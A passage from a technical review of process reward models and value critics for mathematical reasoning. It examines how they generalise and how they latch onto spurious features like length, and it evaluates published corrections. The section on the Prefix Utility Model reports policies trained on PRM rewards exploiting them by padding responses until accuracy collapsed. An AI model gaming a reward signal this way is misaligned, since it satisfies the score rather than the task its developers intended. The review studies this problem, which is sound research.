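They infer that the reasoning critic has learned patterns that carry over to new problems, while the one-pass critic has learned more patterns specific to its training data. The reasoning critic's relative advantage supports this, since it exceeds 50% on AIME and is smallest on familiar problems. The absolute errors are less clear evidence, because both critics have smaller errors on AIME and GPQA than on their training data, and the absolute gap between them is largest on MATH500, the mildest shift.

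Errors on AIME may be low partly because the policy rarely succeeds there. If 5% of the prefixes had a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0, a critic that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.05, slightly below the one-pass critic's 0.0524. Reporting the error of the best constant prediction for each dataset would make the results easier to interpret. MATH500 is easier, and a critic trained on harder problems may underestimate how often the policy succeeds there.

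The comparison has two other weaknesses. One-pass critics varied sharply between seeds in the fitting test, but this table gives a single figure for each. The reasoning critic's prompt also includes the policy's average success rate on the dataset. If Shan and colleagues updated that number for each test set, which the paper doesn't specify, the reasoning critic had information about the difficulty of the new problems that the one-pass critic lacked.

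### New questions and new styles of solution

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps. They illustrate unfamiliar steps with a puzzle about the sums of five numbers, where GPT-4o analyses the sums and calculates, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tries out possibilities. A process reward model (PRM) trained on one of these styles may misjudge the others. Their PRM scores whether steps are correct, so changing the policy changes the text it scores but not what the score means.

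Before their PRM evaluates a step, it retrieves solved questions with a similar meaning, then searches their solutions for similar steps. It takes the retrieved questions and steps as input along with the new solution. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench for versions with and without each stage, and for two other models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
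| No retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Similar steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| Similar questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Retrieval helped on all four sets, but its largest gain was 9 points on GSM8K, the easiest set, which public PRM training data already covers. The retrieved examples therefore seem to help with familiar problems too, so the gains on competition problems (4.4 and 6.4 points) don't by themselves show that retrieval corrects for a shift. The comparison doesn't group solutions by the model that wrote them, so it can't show how much an unfamiliar style matters.

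GPT-4o is a useful reference because it is a general-purpose model that was not trained specifically to score steps. It scores 26 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, so much of a PRM's decline could come from harder mathematics. Skywork's PRM falls by 50 points, and shortcuts learned in training might explain some of the additional decline. But this PRM estimates the chance of success, so it should give a correct step a low score if the policy would probably fail from there. ProcessBench counts that low score as an error.

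### Beyond mathematics

If a PRM relied mainly on features specific to mathematics, it should be little help in choosing computer programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used each to select among programs written by three policies. The table shows their average accuracy (in percent) over four programming benchmarks.

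| Policy | One sample | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the code PRM in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This is good evidence that the mathematics PRM learned something useful outside mathematics. However, the code PRM may be a weak standard, because Chen and colleagues kept mathematical labels only when several language models agreed on where the error was, and they don't describe the same filtering for code.

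Successful transfer doesn't rule out spurious features either. Chen and colleagues found that their PRM gave higher scores to solutions that reconsider earlier steps. If policies that do this also tend to succeed at programming, the preference will transfer to programming, whether or not reconsidering helps with a particular problem. The test also covers only finished programs, so it doesn't show whether the PRM can estimate the value of half-written ones.

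Qiao and colleagues tested their standard PRM on MMStar, a benchmark of general questions about images. Using the PRM to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 66.3% to 67.5%, but a majority vote reached 68.6%. On the vision-only part of MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, the PRM raised accuracy from 45.1% to 50.8%, while a majority vote reached 47.5%. The PRM's training data included general questions about images, so we can't simply attribute the smaller gain on MMStar to an unfamiliar subject.

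### Varying a single correlation

A rise in error on new problems is weak evidence that a value model has learned a spurious feature. The problems may be too hard for the model to judge, it may lack the computation to estimate their values, or the policy may have changed. A decisive experiment would hold difficulty, computation and the policy fixed, and vary only how strongly one feature correlates with success in the training data.

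Suppose a researcher collects prefixes with and without a feature F, such as a restatement of the question, and uses rollouts to label each one high-value or low-value. The researcher then builds three training sets of 1,000 prefixes each from this pool.

| Training set | F, high value | F, low value | No F, high value | No F, low value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | +0.6 |
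| None | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | −0.6 |

Half of the prefixes in each set have F, and half have a high value. Each problem should supply the same number of high-value and low-value prefixes to every set, so that difficulty is the same throughout. Length and other features that tend to accompany F should be balanced in the same way. The final labels should come from fresh rollouts, because the rollouts used for sorting will have put some prefixes in the high-value group by luck.

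The researcher then trains the same kind of model on each set and tests all three on pairs of new prefixes. The two prefixes in a pair differ only in F, and rollouts have confirmed that their values are nearly equal. If the first model scores prefixes with F higher, the second scores both about equally and the third scores those without F higher, the correlation in the training data must have caused the difference. Hard problems, limited capacity and a new policy would affect all three models in the same way, so if all three do equally badly on AIME, for example, F isn't the reason. Running beam search with each model would show how much the learned correlation lowers accuracy.

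None of the transfer and calibration studies described above ran this test on prefix values. Chen and colleagues came closest in one respect, because they used the same amount of training data, 400,000 examples, from each of three mathematics datasets. But the datasets differ in their solutions and labels, so many correlations changed at once. The 2024 experiments by Ma, Chen and colleagues varied the reward model's input rather than how often a feature accompanied success.

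Shan and colleagues found differences between random seeds, so each training set would need several runs, at least for one-pass critics. Including reasoning critics would also test the claim that they learn patterns that transfer better. If they do, their preference for F should change less from one training set to the next.

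## Corrections that have been tested

If developers know which feature inflates a score, they can try to subtract its contribution. Otherwise, they can change the comparisons a model learns from, the quantity it predicts, or the mistakes included in its training data. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with process reward models (PRMs) for mathematics.

### Subtracting the effect of length

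Zheng and colleagues, who had reported that lengthened steps get higher scores, combine three corrections. A length penalty subtracts a small fixed amount from the score for every token in a step. A bias estimator, a separate 0.5-billion-parameter model, learns to output a number that correlates with the step's length. Before the estimator reads a step, they replace each token with a random one at most five places away in the vocabulary list, which scrambles the meaning but keeps the length. Joint training updates the PRM and the estimator together and pushes the correlation between the PRM's scores and step length towards zero.

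Write r for the PRM's score, s for the estimator's output (both between 0 and 1) and ℓ for the step's length. The corrected score is:

r × s − c × s − α × ℓ = s × (r − c) − α × ℓ

The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. Zheng and colleagues found that c = 1.1 generally worked well. Since r is below 1, r − c is then always negative, so a larger s lowers the score. But c = 0.7 worked best with solutions from one generator, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. At that setting, a larger s raises the score of any step that the PRM scores above 0.7. If s grows with length, this part of the correction favours longer steps among these high-scoring steps, which is the opposite of its purpose.

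The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of the solution chosen from 16, averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus. The columns show which model wrote the solutions.

| Version of the PRM | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2 | 48.4 | 44.7 |
| Bias estimator only | 58.2 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| Estimator and penalty | 60.1 | 49.2 | 45.5 |
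| Joint training, no penalty | 60.7 | 48.8 | 45.5 |
| All three | 61.5 | 49.3 | 45.9 |

The full method gained 3.6 points with Llama's solutions and 1.1 points with each of the others. The penalty and the estimator did almost nothing on their own.

Each set of 16 contained eight original solutions and a lengthened copy of each. Choosing an original over its own copy shortens the selected text but leaves the answer unchanged, so the drop in average length with Llama's solutions, from 440 tokens to 258, is partly due to the test's design. The accuracy gain is more meaningful because it requires choosing a different solution. But half of the candidates were added to trigger the bias, so the gain might be smaller among 16 ordinary solutions.

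The correction also helped with stronger policies. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Its effect was less consistent across PRMs. Adding the estimator and penalty to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 2.2 points with Llama's solutions, but adding them to EurusPRM lost 0.9 points with MetaMath's.

### When length carries information

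Length can be real evidence of whether a step is valid. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, and their tests show that a correction for length can go too far. Their main results use α = 0.0001, which takes 0.01 off the score for every 100 tokens. At α = 0.1, ten tokens lower the score by as much as the PRM's whole range, so the search mostly picks the solution whose longest step is shortest. Accuracy with Llama's solutions then fell to 53.7%, below the uncorrected PRM, and with MetaMath's it fell from 48.2% to 35.3%. Without the accuracy of a random choice for comparison, it is hard to tell whether short solutions were worse than average or the penalty simply outweighed the useful information in the PRM's scores.

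For comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested two older methods that estimate the bias from the average score of nearby examples and subtract it. On Llama's solutions to MATH500, these methods lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 40.4% and 39.0%. They also selected longer solutions than the uncorrected PRM did, although they were meant to remove a preference for length.

Problem difficulty could explain this. Hard problems tend to have long solutions and low scores, so longer texts may score lower on average across problems even if the PRM favours length within each problem. Subtracting the overall trend would then give long solutions a bonus. Joint training has a similar weakness if its batches mix problems. The two effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero and nothing for the training to correct. Calculating the correlation separately for each problem would avoid this.

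### Averaging over suspicious features

Length is easy to measure, but many misleading features have no name. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, look for them in the PRM's internal activations:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a small network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only some of which are active at once.
2. Label steps from beam search as 1 if they are wrong but score highly, and as 0 otherwise.
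3. Compare each feature's average activation in the two groups, and select the feature if its t-statistic is above 4 or below −4.
4. To score a new step, set the selected features to each of several values, run the PRM each time, and average the scores.

The last step uses the backdoor formula, which has the same form as the correction for FuzzyBear:

adjusted score = Σ_z P(z) × score(step, with the feature set to z)

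P(z) is how often the value z occurs in the data. In the forest, the formula accounted for hidden information that had influenced the agent's choice. Here the PRM computes the feature from the text it is scoring, so nothing is hidden. The formula only stops the feature from separating one step from another, which helps if the feature is unrelated to success and hurts if it is related.

The selection procedure doesn't reliably tell these cases apart. The group labelled 0 includes all correct steps, so a feature that detects a real error can pass the test as easily as one that detects a stock phrase. Comparing wrong steps with high scores to wrong steps with low scores would be better, because correctness would then be the same in both groups. The threshold is also lenient. With 5,000 steps in one group and 100,000 in the other, a difference of 6% of a standard deviation passes.

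The labels may also contain mistakes. One of the paper's examples of a high-scoring error is a solution to a polynomial problem. The accompanying text describes a sign error, but the printed solution is correct.

Despite these problems, the method raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons with a beam width of 4. The average gain was 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K, across two PRMs and three policies. One policy, Llama-3.2-3B, gained about as much as the others even though the autoencoders were not trained on any of its output. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average, while adjusting random features changed almost nothing. That control is weak, because a random feature may have little influence on the score.

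Song and colleagues also tried a beam width of 2. With or without the correction, average accuracy was within about 0.1 points of that at width 4, so these experiments provide little evidence about wide searches.

### Comparing two steps after the same prefix

Agrawal and colleagues avoid having to identify the misleading feature. Their method, PRISM, gives the PRM a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, training minimises:

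−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The contrastive loss depends on the difference between the correct step's score and the wrong step's score, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels, including the problem's difficulty and the style of the earlier text. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, ordinary training pushes the wrong step's score towards zero, even though much of that step may be sound, while the contrastive loss only widens the gap.

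The human labels in PRM800K supply about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raise the total to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, stating the root counts as a wrong next step if the simplifications that lead to it are still missing. They discard the pairs that the original PRM ranks incorrectly, because very hard pairs can destabilise training, and train on the rest in order of difficulty. However, the discarded pairs include some of the clearest examples of the fault they want to fix.

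The table gives error rates on PRMBench for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| PRISM (contrastive loss, 132,000 pairs) | 47.1 | 12.7 |

The extra pairs helped much more with the contrastive loss than with the ordinary one. Part of the change may come from stricter scoring, since the contrastive loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores and both error rates depend on the cutoff. Agrawal and colleagues therefore varied the cutoff, and PRISM still had the better trade-off between the two errors.

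### Do later steps teach a new shortcut?

When PRISM uses a later step as the wrong option, both steps may be mathematically correct and differ only in their order. The PRM could then reduce its loss by learning to recognise steps that sound like they come late in a solution, such as those with "therefore" or a final answer. It would give lower scores to a policy that skips routine algebra, without getting better at finding arithmetic errors.

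The category scores on PRMBench seem to support this concern. PRISM raised the score for detecting circular logic from 55.0 to 66.0, but left the average for soundness at 71.0. But contrastive training on the 12,000 pairs had already raised the circular logic score to 63.2, so most of that gain came before the later steps.

The results on ProcessBench are more troubling. After three rounds of training, PRISM located 58.5% of errors on OlympiadBench, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of fully correct solutions, down from 85.5%. (The paper's column labels for these two rates appear to be swapped.) The F1 score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. A PRM that penalises late-sounding steps would reject more correct solutions, but so would one that had become stricter in general. To tell these apart, a researcher could delete a routine step from correct solutions, keep the cases where the policy still succeeds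 equally often, and check whether PRISM lowers the next step's score more than the original PRM does.

In the paper's plots, PRISM did better than the original PRM in both beam search and best-of-N. The tests covered MATH-500, AIME 2024 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The gains were larger with a Llama policy than with the Qwen policies. The MATH-500 test used only 100 problems, so the standard error of each accuracy figure can be as high as 5 percentage points.

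A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K when trained with PRISM as the reward, and 31.2% with the original PRM. On MATH-500 it reached 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the original PRM, and on two other benchmarks PRISM did slightly worse. The comparison leaves out the policy's accuracy before this training, so both rewards may have made it worse.

### Cancelling difficulty by subtraction

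Setlur and colleagues remove the effect of problem difficulty without using pairs, by training on each step's advantage, Q(prefix, step) − V(prefix). A problem that is easy before the step is usually still easy after it, so its easiness cancels in the subtraction.

The feature F from the earlier example, an opening that starts with calculation rather than a plan, shows how much this can matter. In the version where F does harm, it has no effect on easy problems, so the advantage of the opening step there is zero. On hard problems, the average success rate is 0.20. An opening with F lowers it to 0.10, an advantage of −0.10, and an opening without F raises it to 0.225, an advantage of +0.025. Because 80% of the openings with F come from easy problems and 80% of those without it come from hard ones, the averages are:

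| Opening | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With F | 74% | 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.02 |
| Without F | 36% | 0.8 × 0.025 = +0.02 |

A model without information about difficulty would learn to prefer F if trained on the success rates and to avoid it if trained on the advantages. But the advantages give a much weaker signal, with a gap of 4 points instead of 38, and they are noisier because each one depends on two sets of rollouts.

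Training on advantages differs from taking the difference between two scores from an ordinary value model. A model that had learned the success rates would score the question alone at 0.55 and an opening with F at 0.74, so the opening would still get a false advantage of +0.19. Taking the difference limits the error to the step where F first appears, because both prefixes contain F at later steps and its effect cancels, provided it adds the same amount each time.

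### Predicting how much a prefix helps

Zhou, Cao and Ye (*From Correctness to Utility*, 2026) apply the same subtraction to the whole prefix. They define a prefix's gain as the rate at which a model solves the problem with the prefix minus the rate without it. They have six small models complete each prefix eight times. They then standardise each model's gains, average them across models, and train a Prefix Utility Model (PUM) to predict which of two prefixes of the same problem has the higher average.

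The subtraction turns out to have no effect on these comparisons. Write q(A) and q(B) for a student's success rates from two prefixes and q₀ for its success rate from the question alone. Then:

gain(A) − gain(B) = [q(A) − q₀] − [q(B) − q₀] = q(A) − q(B)

Standardising weights some students more than others but doesn't reintroduce q₀, so PUM's labels rank two prefixes as a weighted average of the students' prefix values would. Zhou and colleagues compare PUM with PQM, a value-based model trained on the same solutions, to isolate the effect of predicting gain instead of value. But subtracting q₀ can't account for PUM's lead, which must come from something else, such as how they chose the pairs or how many students they used.

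The pairs do block some shortcuts. When the two prefixes come from different solutions, their lengths differ by at most 5%, so length is almost useless for telling them apart. Seven models wrote the solutions, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising one model's style. Every prefix also stops before the final answer, so PUM can't learn to read the answer and ignore the reasoning. But this means PUM gets no training on mistakes in the last line. In one of the paper's examples, it chose a solution that was correct until its final simplification.

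Zhou and colleagues tested PUM in much wider beam searches than those used to test the other corrections. The next table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent, with 4, 20 and 100 candidates per step. CRM is a reward model that links partial solutions to their final outcomes.

| Guide | Qwen2.5-3B: 4 | 20 | 100 | Llama-3.1-8B: 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | 66.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
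| PQM | 65.6 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| CRM | 67.6 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| PUM | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 68.0 | 73.6 |

With the Llama policy, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 100 nearly halved the accuracy of PRM-guided search but raised PUM's by 16 points. An error tied to a feature would be expected to cause such a decline, and the paper's three printed examples suggest that the feature is verbosity. In those examples, the solutions selected with the PRM are two to three and a half times as long as those selected with PUM, and one ends without an answer. The search limits how far it extends a solution, so unfinished solutions may account for part of the decline.

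PUM also worked with a policy stronger than any model used to build it. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, best-of-N accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

PUM also worked as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on PUM's scores alone reached an average accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 47.9% for the PRM, 48.8% for PQM and 55.2% for checking final answers. In the PRM and PQM runs, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the responses grew longer. The reward formulas explain only part of this. The PRM's reward was the step score minus 0.5, so training reinforced any padding that scored above 0.5. PUM's reward was the change in score, which is zero for padding that leaves the score unchanged. But PQM's reward was also a change in score, and its accuracy still collapsed.

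Zhou and colleagues then selected 5,700 problems that the starting policy had failed 16 times in a row. After 20 updates, the policy trained on PUM's scores was about 21 points ahead of the one trained on final answers. A learned score can therefore help where correct answers are too rare to provide a signal, a question that the AIME experiments by Tiwari and colleagues had left open.

### Correct steps or useful steps

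Zhou and colleagues argue that a score should measure usefulness, because a valid step can leave the rest of the solution fragile, and an incomplete or unusual opening can contain the key idea. Agrawal and colleagues instead want a PRM to rank correct steps above plausible but wrong ones, since false positives lead a search or a policy into flawed reasoning.

The usefulness of a prefix, unlike its correctness, depends on who finishes the solution. In the PUM experiments, the more students differed in ability, the less they agreed about how useful a prefix was. A version of PUM that gave more weight to weak students worked better with the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and one that favoured strong students worked better with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

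Correctness scores are a poor way to choose among steps that are all correct. Suppose a planner has eight correct next steps, of which seven restate the problem and one makes progress. A perfect correctness score would give all eight the same value. A real PRM's scores would differ slightly, perhaps because of wording, and the planner would choose based on those differences. A spurious feature can therefore determine which step the planner chooses even when the PRM judges correctness almost perfectly.

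A planner that only has to reach the right answer needs the value of each prefix under its own policy. If the reasoning must also be sound, the planner could exclude incorrect steps and then rank the rest by value.

The PUM experiments don't settle the dispute, because the PRM they use to represent correctness was trained on the rollout labels in *Math-Shepherd*, which also measure a form of usefulness. A fairer test would compare PUM with a PRM trained on human judgments of the same solutions.

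### Training against an adversary

A PRM trained on a fixed set of wrong steps can learn to spot giveaways in those steps instead of the errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed set with a second model, the generator, which rewrites correct steps to make them wrong. The PRM receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator receives 1 if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct.

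This arrangement discourages shortcuts because if the PRM relies on phrasing to detect wrong steps, the generator can get more reward by changing the phrasing. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct steps from the dataset, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect the kinds of wrong steps generated earlier.

The weak point is the rule for deciding whether a generated step is wrong. It compares the step with a reference solution by text similarity, the names and numbers mentioned, and the order of operations. A correct step that uses an unusual method could fail this comparison. The generator would then be rewarded for writing valid but unfamiliar mathematics, and the PRM would learn to reject it.

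Juneja and colleagues trained both models, each with 8 billion parameters, on MATH. The table shows the accuracy gain, in points, when four other models were guided by this PRM instead of ReST-MCTS, a PRM whose labels come from tree search. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Policy | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 |
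| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 |

The method gained nothing on problems like those in its training data but several points on unfamiliar ones, as would be expected if the PRM relied less on features specific to its training set. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.2 for GPT-OSS-20B. The policies sampled at most five candidates per step, so the PRM was not tested on the large pools in which a planner is most likely to find the PRM's remaining errors.

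### How demanding the tests were

| Correction | Widest search | New problems | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correction (Zheng and colleagues) | Best of 16, half of them lengthened copies | GSM-Plus; six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test | Yes, including Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Causal Reward Adjustment (Song and colleagues) | Beam width 4 | No, only new questions from GSM8K and MATH | One, Llama-3.2-3B |
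| PRISM (Agrawal and colleagues) | Beam search and best-of-N, shown in plots | AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench | One from another family, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Prefix Utility Model (Zhou and colleagues) | Beam search with 100 candidates; best of 128 | GAOKAO2023 (Chinese university entrance exam), AIME 2025 | Yes, including Qwen2.5-32B |
| Adversarial training (Juneja and colleagues) | Five candidates per step | JEEBench, OlympiadBench, SciBench | Four, from the GPT-OSS and Gemma families |
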